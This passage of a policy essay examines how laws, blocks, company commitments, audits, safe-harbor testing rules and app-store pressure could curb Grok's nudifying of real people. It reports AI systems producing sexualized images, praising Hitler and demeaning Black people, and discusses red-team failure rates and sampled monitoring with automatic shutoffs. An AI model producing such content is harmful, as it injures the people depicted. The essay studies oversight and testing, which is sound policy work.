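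The word "designed" in the British ban fits an app that advertises undressing people, but it fits Grok less well because people also use Grok to restore old photographs and draw cartoons. Prosecutors could point to Grok's "spicy" mode, but a mode for adult content isn't necessarily designed for nonconsensual content. The EU dealt with this problem by adding a rule for general tools with inadequate safeguards. If British courts read "designed" narrowly, the ban will mostly affect dedicated apps.

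### Blocking Grok altogether

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok without waiting for new laws on nudification tools. They did so in January, shortly before X announced its limits on January 14, and the Philippines followed within days.

The blocks were short. The Philippines restored access after about a week. Malaysia did so on January 23, after its communications regulator said X had introduced the required safety measures. Indonesia conditionally lifted its block on February 1, after X sent a letter describing its steps to prevent misuse. Indonesian officials said they could block Grok again if they found further violations.

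A block on Grok takes effect within hours and doesn't require proof of who made a picture. The company loses users immediately, while a fine can take years. But a block also cuts off everyone who uses Grok for ordinary purposes, and people can get around it. X stayed available, so people in countries that blocked Grok could still come across pictures it had posted for users elsewhere.

It is hard to tell how much the blocks influenced X. X announced its limits within days of the blocks, but Ofcom had also just opened its investigation, and Apple was privately threatening to remove Grok from its store. The governments also had to rely heavily on the company's assurances when they lifted the blocks. Reuters reporters in the US and the UK were still getting sexualized images from Grok in late January, after Malaysia had restored access, though Grok may have behaved differently in Malaysia.

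### An image editor that sometimes fails

Under Minnesota's law, a company could owe millions of dollars even if its image editor refuses almost every request to undress a real person. In OpenAI's test of its newest image generator, 0.52% of the requests designed to produce forbidden sexual content succeeded. If 10,000 people asked the editor to undress someone in Minnesota and the same share succeeded, it would produce 52 images, and the company could owe up to $26 million (52 × $500,000).

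This gives the company equally strong reasons to improve its filter and to refuse harmless requests. The safest policy would be to reject any edit that shows more of a person's skin, including a customer's request to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it. A large company might accept losing such requests, while a small one might drop image editing entirely.

The EU would probably allow the same editor, because its safeguards would match or exceed those of rival products and the company could show that they worked. It is harder to decide how much failure is too much, because the ban requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" forbidden images but gives no percentage. Comparing rival products helps when one is clearly worse, but less so when every company in the market has weak safeguards. Even then, the requirement to make such images sufficiently unlikely should count against them.

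The EU ban would apply more clearly to Grok's output in January if the images had been explicit. Simple requests worked, so the output was foreseeable and reproducible, and the rival chatbots that Reuters tested refused. But Reuters' reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so many of the pictures they received may fall outside the ban.

The British ban would probably not apply to a general editor that fails occasionally, since nobody designed it for abuse. A national block would be disproportionate, because every user would lose the editor over the fraction of a percent of deliberate misuse attempts that succeed.

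### Hate speech and impersonation

None of the three tool bans would have applied to Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, because they cover only sexual or intimate material. The EU and Minnesota bans also don't cover text, so Meta's chatbots could produce the demeaning paragraph about Black people that the company's internal standards allowed, or hold a romantic conversation with a child, without breaking either ban.

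The bans cover impersonation only when it is sexual. Meta's celebrity chatbots could keep using a singer's name and face and insisting they were her. The EU ban could apply if one produced a realistic picture of the singer that exposed her intimate parts. That ban also covers audio, so it could apply if a chatbot imitated her voice in a sexually explicit recording.

Extending a tool ban to hate speech would be difficult. An image editor that can't undress real people is still useful for nearly everything else, but a chatbot that can't produce a racist argument may also be unable to quote one for a history lesson or help someone rebut it. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hateful speech, so a law like Minnesota's would be much harder to defend in court if it covered racist text.

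A government can block a chatbot over any kind of content, but that also makes blocking easy to abuse. In July 2025, a Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's posts because they insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, even though X's rules allow users to insult politicians.

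## What would make a company apply its rules to its own AI?

A company can obey every ban on nudification tools while its AI publishes other material, such as hate speech, that would get a user suspended. Other ways to get the company to apply its rules to its AI include a promise by the company itself and pressure from the businesses it depends on.

### A promise with an off switch

X could state in writing that its rules bind Grok and specify what happens when Grok breaks them. This idea doesn't appear to have a prominent backer, though it follows from the complaint that X punishes users and spares its own AI. Meta already applies its Community Standards to AI-generated content, but its policy page sets no penalty for a Meta product that breaks them.

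X showed that it can suspend Grok when it paused the chatbot's text replies in July 2025, but managers made that decision after the posts had spread. An automatic rule would suspend the chatbot without a manager's decision, much as US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day.

Suppose X had promised to switch off Grok's image editing whenever more than 1% of the pictures Grok published broke the rules for users. (The threshold is invented for this example.) Every hour, reviewers would check a random sample of 1,000 pictures, each shown with the request and the original photograph, and more than ten violations would trigger the shutoff. Three reviewers could keep up at ten seconds a picture, and even at a minute a picture, 17 would be enough.

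In the New York Times' sample from the first week of January, at least 41% of Grok's images were sexual images of women. If only one in ten of those broke X's rules, each hourly sample would have contained about 41 violations, four times the limit. Revealing pictures were also common in AI Forensics' sample from the week after Christmas, so the switch would probably have turned the feature off before the surge.

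This assumes that the reviewers counted bikini edits. X's 2024 rule left that unclear, so they might have found hardly any violations.

A percentage limit also allows a lot of abuse on a busy service. If Grok published 20,000 pictures an hour, 200 of them could be forbidden without exceeding a 1% limit. The company could also halve the rate without preventing any violations, by launching a cartoon feature that added 20,000 harmless pictures an hour to the total. A second limit, on the total number of violations, would address this. But hostile users could deliberately push Grok over either limit by flooding it with bad requests.

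Random variation between samples would also cause some mistaken shutdowns. If the true violation rate were 0.5%, about one sample in 70 would contain more than ten violations, and the feature would shut off roughly every three days. X could wait for two bad samples in a row, but a real failure would then last an hour longer.

A binding promise would also give the company a reason to weaken its rules for users. X widened its rule on non-consensual nudity in August 2026 without committing Grok to it. If the wider rule had also bound Grok, X's managers might have left suggestive pictures out of it, and women would have had less protection from other users as well. X could promise that Grok will always meet the standards in force on a certain date, but it could later withdraw that promise.

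The promise would still have some legal force while it lasted. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the judge read Meta's ban on scam ads as a duty of its users. A promise about what the company's own AI will do is much harder to read that way, and if it proved false, a state could sue the company for making a deceptive statement. Company lawyers may advise against the promise because of that risk.

A legislature could impose the commitment instead, but in the United States that would raise a free-speech problem that a voluntary promise avoids. Lawfare explains that platforms have broad discretion over how they moderate lawful content. A law that forced them to block lawful pictures, however, would face the kind of challenge xAI has brought in Minnesota.

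### A published assessment before launch

The EU already requires very large platforms to assess some new features before launch, but not to publish the results first. A stricter system would require publication before launch and have outside auditors check the assessment.

Two American proposals contain parts of this. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Curtis's office, would require independent audits and defines a "child safety policy" as a public document on how a chatbot's provider protects children. It concerns harm to children, so it wouldn't have helped most of the people Grok undressed. Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, wants states to set up voluntary outside panels to test AI models and applications. Companies that proved they met the standards would receive some legal immunity, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

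Immunity would encourage companies to take part, but it could hurt victims. If a panel had approved Grok in the autumn of 2025, the women now suing xAI might have had a weaker case. Approval can also go out of date quickly. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, suggests that companies may repeat their tests when a model, feature or integration changes materially. X's "Edit Image" button was such a change, because it put an existing ability next to every picture on the site.

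A basic test of the button would have been quick. Reuters' first round of tests in January took three days, and Grok complied in 82% of the attempts. If it had behaved similarly before Christmas, an auditor who tried only five similar requests would have had about a one in 5,000 chance of being refused every time.

Rare failures take much more work to find. If an image editor fails 0.52% of the time, as OpenAI's newest generator did on difficult sexual requests, an auditor needs about 575 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A large company can easily afford that, but a small developer might struggle to pay for it before every update. Lawmakers could require more testing of services with more users.

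Publishing the assessment matters because people at xAI reportedly already knew that Grok would undress people. Managers can ignore an internal warning, but they would find it much harder to launch a feature after publishing a failure rate of 82%. The company could leave out the exact requests so that the assessment didn't also serve as a guide for abusers.

The outside scrutiny Grok received came too late. Common Sense Media published its risk assessment on January 27, about a month after the button appeared, and found that Grok had weak safeguards and did a poor job of identifying users under 18. Earlier that month, India's government had ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

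### Counting the AI's violations separately

Large platforms regularly publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend. They could report their own AI's violations on a separate line. That would fill a gap in xAI's figures, which don't show how many of its child abuse reports were about pictures made by Grok.

The closest existing proposal comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts. The Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* recommends that Meta provide information about the origin of media on a large scale. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* reported in March that the Board also criticized Meta's "AI Info" labels for relying too heavily on users to disclose their use of AI. Knowing where a picture came from is the first step toward counting the output of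 Meta's own AI, but the Board did not ask for that count.

X could easily count what Grok's account posts. It would have more trouble recognizing a picture that someone made in the Grok app, saved and uploaded from a personal account. Hash matching would help, because the company could store a fingerprint of each picture when Grok makes it. Some users would object to a record of their private creations, and heavy cropping or editing would prevent some matches.

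Raw totals can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one, because the company that searches harder finds more violations. Meta deals with this in its reports on users' posts by using samples to estimate how often people see certain kinds of forbidden content. A company could use the same method to estimate how often people see forbidden content from its AI.

A twice-yearly report could not have stopped a nine-day surge. A separate count for the first half of 2025 might have helped, because from that spring onward one xAI worker often saw requests to undress people. If X had counted bikini edits as violations, regulators could then have questioned it months before it added the button.

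### What Meta's Oversight Board can review

X has no equivalent of the Oversight Board, whose members come from outside Meta. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts. It can reject the Board's broader recommendations but must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

Meta's Oversight Board can review AI-made material that users post. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted a sexualized video of a woman that was reportedly AI-generated. According to the Board, Meta's software flagged the video, but Meta didn't prioritize it for human review. Two other users reported it, and one appealed to the Board. In a different case, described in Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave a video up. Meta promised to comply within seven days and to act on identical copies where it could.

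Both cases began with a user's post that Meta decided to leave online. A private answer from Meta AI involves no such post or decision, so a user has no obvious way to bring one to the Board. Users would have had the same problem challenging the internal standards that let Meta's chatbots demean people because of their race, since those standards were instructions for a product. The Board can recommend policy changes when it decides a case, but that doesn't give it control over the chatbots. According to Engadget, the Board's proposed rule on AI-generated content would set out when users must label such content and how Meta penalizes those who break the rule.

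*Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that Board members would like to advise other companies on generative AI, and that some of those companies have privately shown interest. Meta would first have to approve changes to the legal documents that govern the Board, and it had not indicated whether it would. Advising other companies still wouldn't give the Board binding power over Meta's own AI.

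An independent reviewer could have made a difference in January only with access to Grok's requests and safeguards and the power to switch off image editing within hours. The Board usually works far too slowly for that. It decided the Instagram case in June 2026, about nine months after the video appeared. Ofcom has asked for the power to order interim measures, but a private reviewer could start without waiting for Parliament.

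The drawback is that the company would choose the reviewer's powers and pay for its work, so it could cut the budget or refuse to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome decision. Small companies could share a reviewer to reduce the cost, which would also make the reviewer less dependent on any one of them. Companies and users would need a quick way to appeal, because the reviewer could make mistakes and switching off a whole image editor would stop lawful satire along with the abuse.

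### When a safety test can be a crime

Companies can't fully test whether a model will make child sexual abuse material, because the test itself may produce an illegal image. Riana Pfefferkorn said in an interview for *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* (Landers, Cuevas and Craig) that US law has no exception for research or testing. She said the people trying to stop malicious users work "with one hand tied behind their backs", because they must obey a law that those users ignore.

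Developers therefore test harmless substitutes. Thorn, the child safety nonprofit, reasons that a model able to make pictures of children and of nude adults can also combine the two. Removing one of those subjects from the training data may not prevent this. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describes preliminary results from a team that includes Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. The researchers filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. Such tests can show that a safeguard is weak, but they can't prove that a model is safe.

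Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues want Congress to create a safe harbor, a law that would protect responsible testers from prosecution. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute them, though a later administration could withdraw that promise. The department adopted a similar policy in 2022 for cybersecurity researchers who act in good faith. Some states, including Arkansas, already have exceptions for testing, but these don't protect testers from federal prosecution.

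*Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), from Senator Cornyn's office, announced another bill, which would encourage developers to find and remove known abuse images from their training data. The bill would protect companies that follow its guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. It could make models safer, but it wouldn't let anyone test what a finished model produces.

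A safe harbor could attract offenders who pose as researchers. Pfefferkorn suggests covering only a company's employees and contractors. That would make the law harder to abuse, but it would exclude independent groups such as AI Forensics, which produced some of the earliest evidence about Grok. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress support independent AI safety research more generally. Extending that support to tests for child abuse images would require strict rules on who could run the tests and how they stored or destroyed the results.

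Britain has gone further. The UK government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities as authorized testers. One likely candidate is the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and helps remove abuse images online. Its *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explained that, without this authorization, testers could commit an offense by inadvertently creating an illegal image.

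Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, lets ministers create legal defenses for the testers they authorize, attach conditions and charge fees. It also covers tests for other illegal material, including fake intimate images of adults. But testers get no protection until ministers make regulations, and ministers did not appear to have made any by early December. The Act does not require companies to test their models. When the government announced the scheme, some campaigners said it needed to do more, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

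A safe harbor for testing would have changed little about Grok's pictures of adults, because xAI could have tested those edits on consenting volunteers, as Reuters did with its own reporters. It might have helped the company find weaknesses involving pictures of children before launch. But xAI could also have tested part of its defenses without making any pictures, by checking whether its filter blocked requests before they reached the generator.

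The company would also have needed to want the test results. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but doubts that xAI has much interest in making Grok safer. According to Newser's summary, Pfefferkorn wrote that xAI could be doing more. She told Mithani that some politicians see legal protection for testers as a favor to large technology companies they think deserve punishment.

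### Pressure from app stores

On January 9, 2026, Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores at least until an investigation was complete, and to reply by January 23 (Digital Policy Alert, *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google*, 2026). Both stores prohibit apps that facilitate child exploitation or contain offensive sexual material. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, quotes the senators as writing that "turning a blind eye" would make a mockery of the stores' moderation.

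Apple replied on January 30, but the public learned of its letter only in April, when NBC News obtained it. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple had found that X and Grok both broke its guidelines and had demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After xAI submitted revisions, Apple decided that X's problems were largely fixed but Grok's were not, and warned that it could remove Grok from the store. It later approved another version of Grok. Google's answer was still not public in mid-April, when iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* covered the dispute.

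The effect of Apple's threat is hard to measure. The Next Web attributes X's changes in January to it, but several governments were also acting against Grok at the time. NBC News found that users could still get around some of the restrictions.

App stores have little influence over what people do on a website, and Apple's guideline against "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content is vague enough to cover much lawful speech. The negotiations were also secret, so neither users nor victims could challenge the outcome. Removing X, as the senators asked, would have made a major social network harder to reach because of one feature. Apple's demand for changes to the apps was more proportionate.

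Apple was also in a dispute with Musk, who had accused it of favoring ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store and threatened to sue (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI's Sam Altman*). If Apple had removed Grok five months later, Musk could have presented the removal as more evidence of unfair competition. iDrop News thought Apple had been gentler with Grok than with similar apps from less prominent companies. But some of those apps had stayed available too. In April, Senator Ossoff's office cited an investigation that had found dozens of nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores (*Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps*, 2026).

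### Payment companies and advertisers

Payment companies gained more influence over Grok on X in January, when X limited image generation there to subscribers. A card company could have refused to process those subscriptions until X fixed the feature. None appears to have done so publicly.

Pressure from payment companies can work very quickly. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub after a New York Times column about abuse videos on the site. Within days, Pornhub had removed millions of videos from unverified accounts. But this pressure can also force the removal of lawful material. In July 2025, the game store itch.io hid its adult games from search, including many lawful ones, after payment companies raised concerns.

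Advertisers can leave X without proving that anyone broke the law, but they may hesitate to act together. In August 2024, X sued a group of advertisers over an alleged illegal boycott, and an advertising industry initiative at the center of the lawsuit shut down the same week. Losing advertisers may also hurt X less than it once did, because its parent group now earns money from rockets and satellite internet.
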